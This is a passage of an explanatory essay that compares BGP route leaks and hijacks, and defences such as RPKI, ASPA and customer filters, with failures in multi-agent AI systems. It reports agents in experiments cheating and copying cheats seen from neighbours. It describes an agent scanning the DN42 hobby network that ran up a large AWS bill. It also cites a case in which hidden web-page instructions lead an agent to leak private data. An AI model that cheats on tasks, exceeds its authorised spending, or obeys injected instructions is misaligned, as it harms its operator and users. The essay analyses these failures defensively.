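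The question itself has a limit that better models would not remove. According to Jin and colleagues, *Who&When* defines a step as a decisive error if correcting it and rerunning the rest would turn failure into success, and the answer is the earliest such step. This is the but-for test again. If two agents each make an error that would ruin the result on its own, correcting either one changes nothing, so neither error counts. Choosing the earliest step also favours the component that triggered a failure over those that spread it. In the YouTube hijack, the rule could never select PCCW, although a filter there would probably have prevented the worldwide outage.

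### Rerunning a failure

A transcript also cannot show whether an earlier event caused the failure or only came before it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that investigators should restore the system to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let it run again. The paper cites a study that used this kind of control to test whether an agent treats its own mistakes differently. The researchers took wrong claims from an agent's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, so the apparent source of a claim affected how often models corrected it.

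A system restored from a saved state can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and had a fixed program, with no language model, continue from each. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs departed from the original. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the original. The final grade was the same in all conditions, so the differences would not have mattered to an investigator interested only in the outcome.

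To repeat a failure among agents with several owners, every company involved would have to restore its own part of the system to the same moment. It may also be impossible to repeat the failure exactly if the models run on a provider's servers. Investigators would then have to reason from the records, as with the YouTube hijack.

Those records would need to cover more than messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. In one example, an agent sends private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. As in 2008, more than one party could have prevented the harm. The developer could have screened the agent's inputs better, and the deployer could have blocked the page.

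### What an identifier can establish

An agent identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests so that others can look up who runs it. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. AS numbers already do this for networks, and they let engineers on other continents see within minutes that AS 17557 was announcing YouTube's addresses. But a network can put another network's number in a path, as the hijackers of Chinese addresses did in July 2026. A cryptographic signature would make an agent's label much harder to forge.

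A genuine label can still be ambiguous. It may refer to a model, one running copy of that model, or all of a customer's agents. An agent may also start other agents that carry the same label or no label at all. If the registry does not check names, the label's entry may name a person who does not exist.

A label also doesn't establish that the owner approved a particular action. An agent with a valid identifier may have exceeded its instructions, or a web page may have misled it. An investigator would need a record of what the owner permitted. Identifiers also do little to show which agent caused a failure when many contributed to it. If every request in Anthropic's job queue had carried a verified name, an investigator would know who had sent each one, but for most agents, the queue would have jammed even without that agent's requests.

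### An agent on a hobby network

A small case from May 2026 raised most of these questions. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) recounts how an account named JertLinc3522 asked on 9 May for help with joining DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise with BGP and other internet technology. The account described itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. Its instructions did not let it write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. Members told it to read the guide and to ask its owner for permission.

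The members could not verify any of this. One thought the message did not read like an agent's and suspected a scam. Others worried that an index would mean scanning everybody's machines. The only evidence about the principal was the account's own statement, and Lan Tian had to deduce the operator's intentions from what the agent did.

The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a $6,531.30 bill from Amazon, whose servers the agent had been using. The account then asked for a refund on the ground that the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. That is at most a claim about causal attribution. The operator had supplied the goal and access to Amazon's services, so principal attribution points to the operator even if the agent chose the servers badly.

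The members' responsibility is harder to judge. They owed the agent no help, but some of them misled it for fun, and one of Lan Tian's headings is "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which refers to outgoing data that Amazon charges for. If those members increased the bill, they share responsibility for the increase, though perhaps not for the cost of the servers that were already running. Amazon could charge the operator without resolving any of this, because it bills whoever holds the account.

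## How routing was repaired and which repairs could work for AI agents

Network operators have four main defences against route leaks: filters on customers' routes, signed records of who may announce a prefix, a mark that limits how far a route may travel, and signed lists of each network's providers. A false route can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Filters on customers' routes

A provider can keep a list of the prefixes that each customer may announce and set its routers to reject everything else. This filter would have stopped MAI's false routes at Sprint in 1997, Pakistan Telecom's at PCCW in 2008 and Allegheny's at Verizon in 2019. It works without any other network cooperating or upgrading.

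Keeping the list accurate is the hard part. Providers usually compile it from public registries, where networks enter their own prefixes and customers, and these entries can be out of date. A missing entry blocks a customer's real routes, while an obsolete one lets a false route through.

### Signed records and the Cox leak

RPKI replaces the registry entry with a signed one. The holder of an address block publishes a Route Origin Authorisation (ROA), which names a prefix, the network that may announce it and, optionally, the longest more specific prefix allowed. A router that checks routes against these records, which engineers call origin validation, puts each route in one of three classes:

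- **Valid:** a record matches the route's prefix, length and origin.
- **Invalid:** records cover the prefix, but none of them matches.
- **Not found:** no record covers the prefix.

Validating networks reject invalid routes and normally accept the rest. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counts 344,209 ROAs at the end of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier. These ROAs name 52,661 networks as origins. *ROV has a hole* (Mattke, 2026) puts global coverage at about 60%, but reports a warning from the Cloudflare engineer Bryton Herdes that long prefixes can bypass the check.

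The benefit was visible on 1 May 2025, when Cox Communications, a large American internet provider, announced 4,651 extra routes. Geoff Huston analysed the leak for APNIC, using a network that accepts invalid routes so that researchers can study them. About 3,400 routes arrived within five minutes, shortly before 16:50 UTC, and most of the others arrived an hour later. The routes disappeared between about 21:30 and 22:40.

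Of the 4,651 leaked routes, 4,644 were RPKI-invalid. Cox had published ROAs for about 95% of the IPv4 prefixes it normally announces, and the leaked routes, presumably more specific pieces of its own blocks, did not match them. Networks that validate routes would therefore have rejected nearly all of the leak, and Huston gives this as the reason much of the internet never noticed it. Huston did not count the networks that rejected the routes, but the explanation follows from how validation works. Cox could have prevented the leak by checking its announcements against its own ROAs, and Huston asks why it does not.

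### The Softaculous hijack

Origin validation works well against mistakes, but in August 2026 an attacker got past it. Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor and other software for hosting companies, kept its update server at the hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner announced 162.55.0.0/16, the address block that contained the server. Its ROA also allowed announcements of smaller blocks within that range, down to a /24.

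At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route to 162.55.80.0/24, which contained the update server, appeared through a small hosting company called NexonHost. According to Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, either somebody had broken into NexonHost or one of its customers had exploited its weak security. The attacker had put Hetzner's number at the end of the path, so the route appeared to come from Hetzner and was RPKI-valid. A stricter record would have changed that:

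| Announcement | Hetzner's record, pieces down to /24 allowed | Strict record, only the /16 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner announces the /16 | Valid | Valid |
| Another network announces the /24 under its own number | Invalid | Invalid |
| An attacker announces the /24 with Hetzner's number at the end | Valid | Invalid |
| Hetzner announces the /24 in an emergency | Valid | Invalid |
| An attacker announces the /16 with Hetzner's number at the end | Valid | Valid |

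Nobody else was announcing that /24, so every router that accepted the false route followed it. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) found that all 368 routers feeding RIPE NCC's collectors held the route at some point. The attacker also used the hijack to obtain a certificate that made a server the attacker controlled look genuine. The certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, tests whether an applicant controls a domain from several places on the internet, but the hijack had spread so widely that all the tests reached the attacker's server. A few Virtualizor installations then received a malicious update.

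The route kept appearing and disappearing, so flap damping at some providers repeatedly suppressed it. On average over the 33 hours, only about 28% of the 368 routers were sending traffic to the attacker. Damping reduced the harm here, although it had made recovery from the AS 7007 leak harder.

Hetzner ended the first wave of the hijack after nearly 12 hours by announcing the /24 itself. It withdrew that route in the afternoon, the hijack returned in the evening, and Hetzner had to announce the /24 again the next morning. Everywan, a network vendor, points out that this remedy relied on the same loose record as the attack. Under a strict record, validating networks would have rejected Hetzner's emergency route too.

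That drawback is smaller than it seems. A network that rejected Hetzner's emergency /24 as invalid would also have rejected the attacker's /24 and kept using the genuine /16. Only networks that did not validate needed the emergency route, and they would have accepted it, though validating networks in between might have kept it from reaching them. Madory recommends strict records and argues that a strict record in this case would have limited the hijack enough for Let's Encrypt's tests to return conflicting results.

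An ordinary customer filter would also have stopped the hijack. In *RTBH and RPKI* (2026), a discussion among European operators, James Bensley asked why NexonHost's provider had accepted the route. Another participant replied that neither company's registered list of customers included Hetzner, "so I assume everything was just unfiltered".

### Checking where a route has been

Origin validation would not have stopped Cloudflare's Miami leak in 2026, because a leaked route can have the correct origin and prefix length and still be passed to networks that should not receive it.

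One repair is an extension to BGP in which the two ends of a session declare their business relationship. *RFC 9234 route leak prevention in the wild!*, a message to network operators, explains that the extension applies the roles in Gao and Rexford's model. If one router is configured to treat the other as a customer, but the other is configured to treat it as a peer, the session does not open, which exposes the misunderstanding before it can cause a leak.

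The extension also defines a mark called Only to Customer, which contains one AS number. A router adds the mark when it sends a route to a customer or peer, and after that the route may travel only to customers. In the earlier example, where a small company leaks a route from provider One to provider Two, provider One would mark the route when sending it to the company. If the company's router supported the extension, it would refuse to send the marked route to provider Two. If it didn't, provider Two's router would reject the route, because a marked route received from a customer is by definition a leak.

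In *BGP Role model*, Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang report finding 67 networks that added the mark to routes they sent to Cloudflare over three months in 2026. Many were route servers or networks owned by individuals, which often run open-source software. By August 2026, Juniper's routers supported the extension, Cisco planned to support it in one of its systems, and Arista, Nokia and Huawei did not support it.

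Routers that do not recognise the mark should pass it on, because it is an optional transitive attribute. To test this, Herdes and colleagues announced two marked prefixes from all of Cloudflare's locations and examined the paths that public collectors recorded. The mark was missing from 33% of the IPv4 paths and 17% of the IPv6 paths. GTT and Arelion, two of the largest networks in the world, appeared in 97% of the IPv4 paths that lacked the mark.

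Arelion and GTT both confirmed that they were removing the mark. They had started stripping attributes to prevent session resets, after malformed attributes caused trouble elsewhere, but this also disabled a defence against route leaks. The 2015 change in error handling (RFC 7606) made such stripping less necessary, but not every router follows it. Arelion stopped removing the mark soon after Cloudflare contacted it, but GTT had not stopped.

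Path validation avoids this dependence on distant networks because nothing has to travel with the route. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers, called an Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA). In the example, Two receives a path that runs from One through the small company. It looks up One's list, finds that the company is not one of One's providers, and rejects the route. If Two does not check, a network further along can still detect that the route went from a provider down to a customer and back up to another provider, as APNIC (2026) explains.

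ASPA also makes forgery harder. If Hetzner had published a list without NexonHost on it, networks that checked could have rejected the August hijack. An attacker can respond by inserting one of the victim's real providers into the path. APNIC notes that this makes the path longer, and so less likely to be chosen, and that it works only if the inserted provider has published no list of its own. But the extra length would not have mattered in August, because the false route was more specific than Hetzner's.

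The number of networks publishing a list grew from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later, about 0.5% of all networks. In February 2026, alexband (2026), posting for the makers of a validation program, reported more than 1,000 lists. Three of the five regional address registries supported them by July, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of the year. But very few networks were using the lists to reject routes, and *RPKI ASPA Profile* (Snijders, 2026) was still a draft standard in July. Bruijnzeels (2026), in *ASPA*, warns that operators will forget to include some of their providers in their lists. Once other networks start to check the lists, they will reject real routes through any missing provider.

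The table compares how the defences would have performed in five incidents if the networks involved had used them and the rightful holders had published their records.

| Incident | Customer filter | Origin validation | Only to Customer | ASPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 7007, 1997 | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Optimiser leak, 2019 | Stops it | Stops it if records are strict | Stops it | Stops it |
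| Cox leak, 2025 | Perhaps | Stops nearly all of it | No effect | No effect |
| Miami leak, 2026 | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Softaculous hijack, 2026 | Stops it | Stops it if records are strict | No effect, since an attacker can omit the mark | Stops it unless the attacker forges more of the path |

### Why a filter mostly protects other people

Customer filters look best in the table and are the oldest defence, yet large providers still go without them. One reason is that the provider pays for the filter while other networks get most of the benefit. Verizon would have needed staff to maintain a filter list for Allegheny and answer complaints when the list was wrong, but in 2019 the filter would have mainly benefited Cloudflare and its users.

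Networks have a clearer incentive to publish records, because doing so protects their own addresses. But a record has an effect only if other networks check it, and a network that checks can still have its traffic misdirected. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) describes a network, AS 37100, that rejected an invalid route to a /24 and kept the valid route to the surrounding /16. It therefore sent its traffic for the /24 towards AS 6762, which did not validate routes, had accepted the false one, and forwarded the traffic to the wrong network. AS 37100 had handled the invalid route correctly, and its routing table contained no sign of the problem.

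A simple model shows how many networks have to filter before a bad route stops spreading. Suppose that each network that accepts the route passes it to k others that have not yet received it, and that a random share f of all networks reject it. Each acceptance then leads on average to k(1 − f) more. The route dies out if that number is below 1, which means

f > 1 − 1/k

| Networks that each one passes the route to (k) | Share that must filter |
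|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 80% |
| 10 | More than 90% |
| 50 | More than 98% |

With k = 10, if 85% of networks filter, each acceptance leads to 1.5 more on average, and the tenth step alone adds about 58. If 95% filter, each leads to only 0.5 more, and the route reaches an average of two networks, including the first. An operator who installs a filter while the share of networks filtering is still low therefore sees little improvement. In *ROV++*, Morillo, Furuness and colleagues likewise found that partial adoption of origin validation gives disappointing protection against hijacks that announce a more specific prefix. In *Securing BGP ASAP*, Furuness, Morris and colleagues expect such attacks to become ineffective once enough networks validate.

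Real networks differ greatly in size, so where the filters are placed matters. Suppose that 5% of networks are large and pass the route to 100 others each, while the remaining 95% pass it to nobody. The average is again k = 5, so if the networks that filter are chosen at random, more than 80% of all networks must filter to stop the spread. But filters at the small networks don't slow the spread, because those networks don't pass the route on. The spread also stops if slightly more than 80% of the large networks filter, which is only about 4% of all networks.

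The model is crude, since it ignores the export custom and the fact that networks often receive the same route from several neighbours, but its main lesson probably holds. Most networks announce only their own addresses, so a small minority determines how far a route travels. This concentration also explains why two companies could remove the Only to Customer mark from so many paths.

### Voluntary norms and American regulation

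If a filter mostly benefits other networks, operators need another reason to install it. The Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) rely on reputation. Member networks promise to filter false announcements, block packets with forged source addresses, keep their contact details current and publish what they intend to announce. Current contact details would have helped in 2019, when Cloudflare's engineers struggled to reach anyone at DQE or Verizon. But the norms are voluntary, and a network that ignores them stays connected.

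The United States has considered going further. In June 2024, its communications regulator, the FCC (2024), proposed requiring broadband providers to write plans for securing their routing. The nine largest would have to file their plans and publish quarterly progress reports on RPKI, according to SecurityWeek. Smaller providers would only have to show their plans on request. Security Boulevard's *FCC Pushes Ahead with Internet Routing Security Requirements* (2024) quotes Commissioner Geoffrey Starks as reasoning that the proposal would get providers that had not yet begun to secure their routing to start.

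Communications Daily (2024) reported industry objections. The trade group ACA Connects said adoption was already accelerating without government intervention, and T-Mobile wanted providers to have wide latitude to write plans that suited their own networks. *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security*, a post for the Internet Society, argued that regulation would undermine the voluntary work of operators around the world.

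The growth in signed records supports the objectors, but the continuing lack of customer filters supports the FCC, because voluntary adoption has worked best where publishing a record protects the publisher. The proposal's focus on large providers also fits the spreading model, although the number of networks a provider passes routes to matters more than its number of subscribers. The proposal has not become a rule. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists it among "Long-Term Actions".

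### Which repairs researchers have tried on AI agents

All the routing defences above exist and work to some extent. For AI agents, a few comparable measures have experimental support, and the others remain proposals.

| Repair | Closest case in networks | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Check work before others use it | Customer filters | One set of experiments, with partial success |
| Proof of authority | ROAs | Proposed |
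| Limits on load | The ARPANET's cap on updates | Proposed |
| Varied timing or thresholds | Random delays between routers | Varied timing worked in one small experiment |
| Circuit breakers | The maximum-prefix limit | Proposed |
| Local rules that guarantee stability | Gao and Rexford's conditions | One rule worked in a small experiment; another has a proof for idealised agents |

**Checks at boundaries.** A router's filter compares a route with a list. Most of what agents send each other, such as summaries and code, can't be checked against a list, so another agent or a person has to judge it. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated much less often when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw, but about a third still did. These agents could still read the rejected code. Removing it from the shared record, as a router drops a rejected route, would probably work better.

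The spreading model gives a rough idea of how strict such a check must be. Each agent in Vaid's networks saw the code of six neighbours, and 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated. At face value, each cheat would lead to about 2.6 more (6 × 0.44), so a check would have to stop over 60% of them to keep cheating from spreading further. The true threshold may be lower because many agents had more than one cheating neighbour. But some agents cheat without an example to copy, so a check on copying alone would not end cheating.

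**Proof of authority.** A signed credential could record what an agent's owner has authorised, just as a ROA records which network may announce a prefix. The Softaculous hijack suggests that genuine but overly broad credentials would be a common weakness. On the hobby network DN42, a credential with a $50 daily spending limit would have kept the loss to the agent's operator small. That limit might also have stopped the agent from doing something useful and urgent, much as a strict ROA would have made Hetzner's emergency route invalid.

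The check is also no more reliable than the process for issuing credentials. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes an attacker who used forged identity documents to buy a connection under another company's AS number from a multinational provider that had not verified who the customer was. Whoever issues agent identifiers would likewise need to verify an owner's identity at registration.

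**Limits on load.** The ARPANET's cap on updates failed in 1980 because it did not cover copies. A limit for agents should therefore apply to the total load on the shared resource. In Huang and colleagues' server experiment, capping each of the five agents at 4 units would have kept their requests within the server's 20 units. But the cap would fail if an agent could start copies of itself and each copy had its own allowance. Allowances would have to be assigned to owners, which again requires reliable identification.

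A limit also doesn't remove the incentive to keep asking. If the system in Anthropic's job-queue experiment had put agents in line and served them in order, they would have gained nothing by asking 30 times a second.

**Varied thresholds.** Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents all stop buying at once if a price rises by 10% within an hour. If their limits are instead spread evenly between 5% and 15%, the same rise stops about half of them, and the seller keeps some customers. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers experiment provides some evidence for variation, since an instruction to vary the timing of moves ended the deadlocks in the one model that received it.

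Variation among components helps when the danger is that they all act at once, but it does little good when some components endanger others by being more permissive. In the session resets of May 2025, for example, the mixture of tolerant and strict routers did more harm than uniform tolerance would have done.

A circuit breaker halts activity when some measurement passes a limit. It can act faster than a person, which matters because, as Reid and colleagues warn, agents may overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene. The maximum-prefix limit is a sensible precaution between companies, but it shut down Optus when used inside the company's own network. A breaker for agents would likewise be safer at the entrance to a shared service than inside every agent. Its designers would need to decide what takes over while activity is halted and how the agents restart without causing another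 surge.

**Local rules that guarantee stability.** Gao and Rexford's proof depends on a hierarchy in which no network is indirectly its own provider. A standard remedy for deadlock in computer science also uses an ordering to rule out circles. In a deadlock, each agent in a circle is waiting for something the next one holds. To prevent this, the designer numbers all the shared resources and lets an agent that holds some of them wait only for one with a higher number than any it holds. A circle is then impossible, because the numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the start.

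Hasan and BusiReddyGari's left-first and right-first rule, which ended the deadlocks in their test, is a simpler rule of this sort. Another is to give each advertising agent its own budget, as suggested by Agrawal and colleagues' theorem about actions whose values add up. Separate budgets make the agents' effects more independent, but customers who see both campaigns could still connect those effects.

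Such guarantees fail if agents ignore the rule. The Only to Customer mark is a useful precedent because it let software apply a custom that operators previously had to remember. Similarly, a tool that refuses out-of-order requests would not depend on each agent following instructions.

### Who could enforce the repairs

Reid and colleagues' three tiers of governance differ in who can introduce these measures. A company that runs every agent can impose all of them, as Facebook or Optus could within their own networks. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, the platform can require credentials and limits for entry, but each member has to trust the others' records. In open environments, no one can set rules for everybody. Each service can check the agents that reach it, but the incentive problem returns because a firm that restrains its own agents takes on a burden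 that mostly benefits others.

The spreading model suggests starting repairs with whatever the most agents share. A few companies supply the leading models, and many agents use the same code repositories and cloud services. These companies are placed like the large networks in routing, so a check at one of them could protect many agents. A mistake at one would also affect many, as happened when GTT and Arelion removed the routing mark.

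In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose building the controls into a market before agents join it. They are concerned that a network of specialised agents could reach general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent had it. They recommend four layers of defence: market design, safety measures within each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. As part of the market design, agents would work in an environment separated from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would verify the agents' actions before these affected the real world.

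This is a design for future networks, and Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of it. Its advantage is that it could be built in from the start, whereas engineers had to add the repairs to BGP while tens of thousands of networks were already running. But many agents already work on the open internet, and requiring human approval for every outside action would remove much of the reason for using them.

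The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, similarly includes traceable identity, interruptibility and stability among many agents in its ten principles for managing agents. It describes practices for multi-agent systems as still being researched.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the four layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated, but that condition is hard to meet. Let's Encrypt's tests from several locations were supposed to be independent, but they all relied on internet routing, and one hijack defeated them all. If the same language model runs the agents, the reviewers and the monitors, a single weakness in that model could make all three fail at once.
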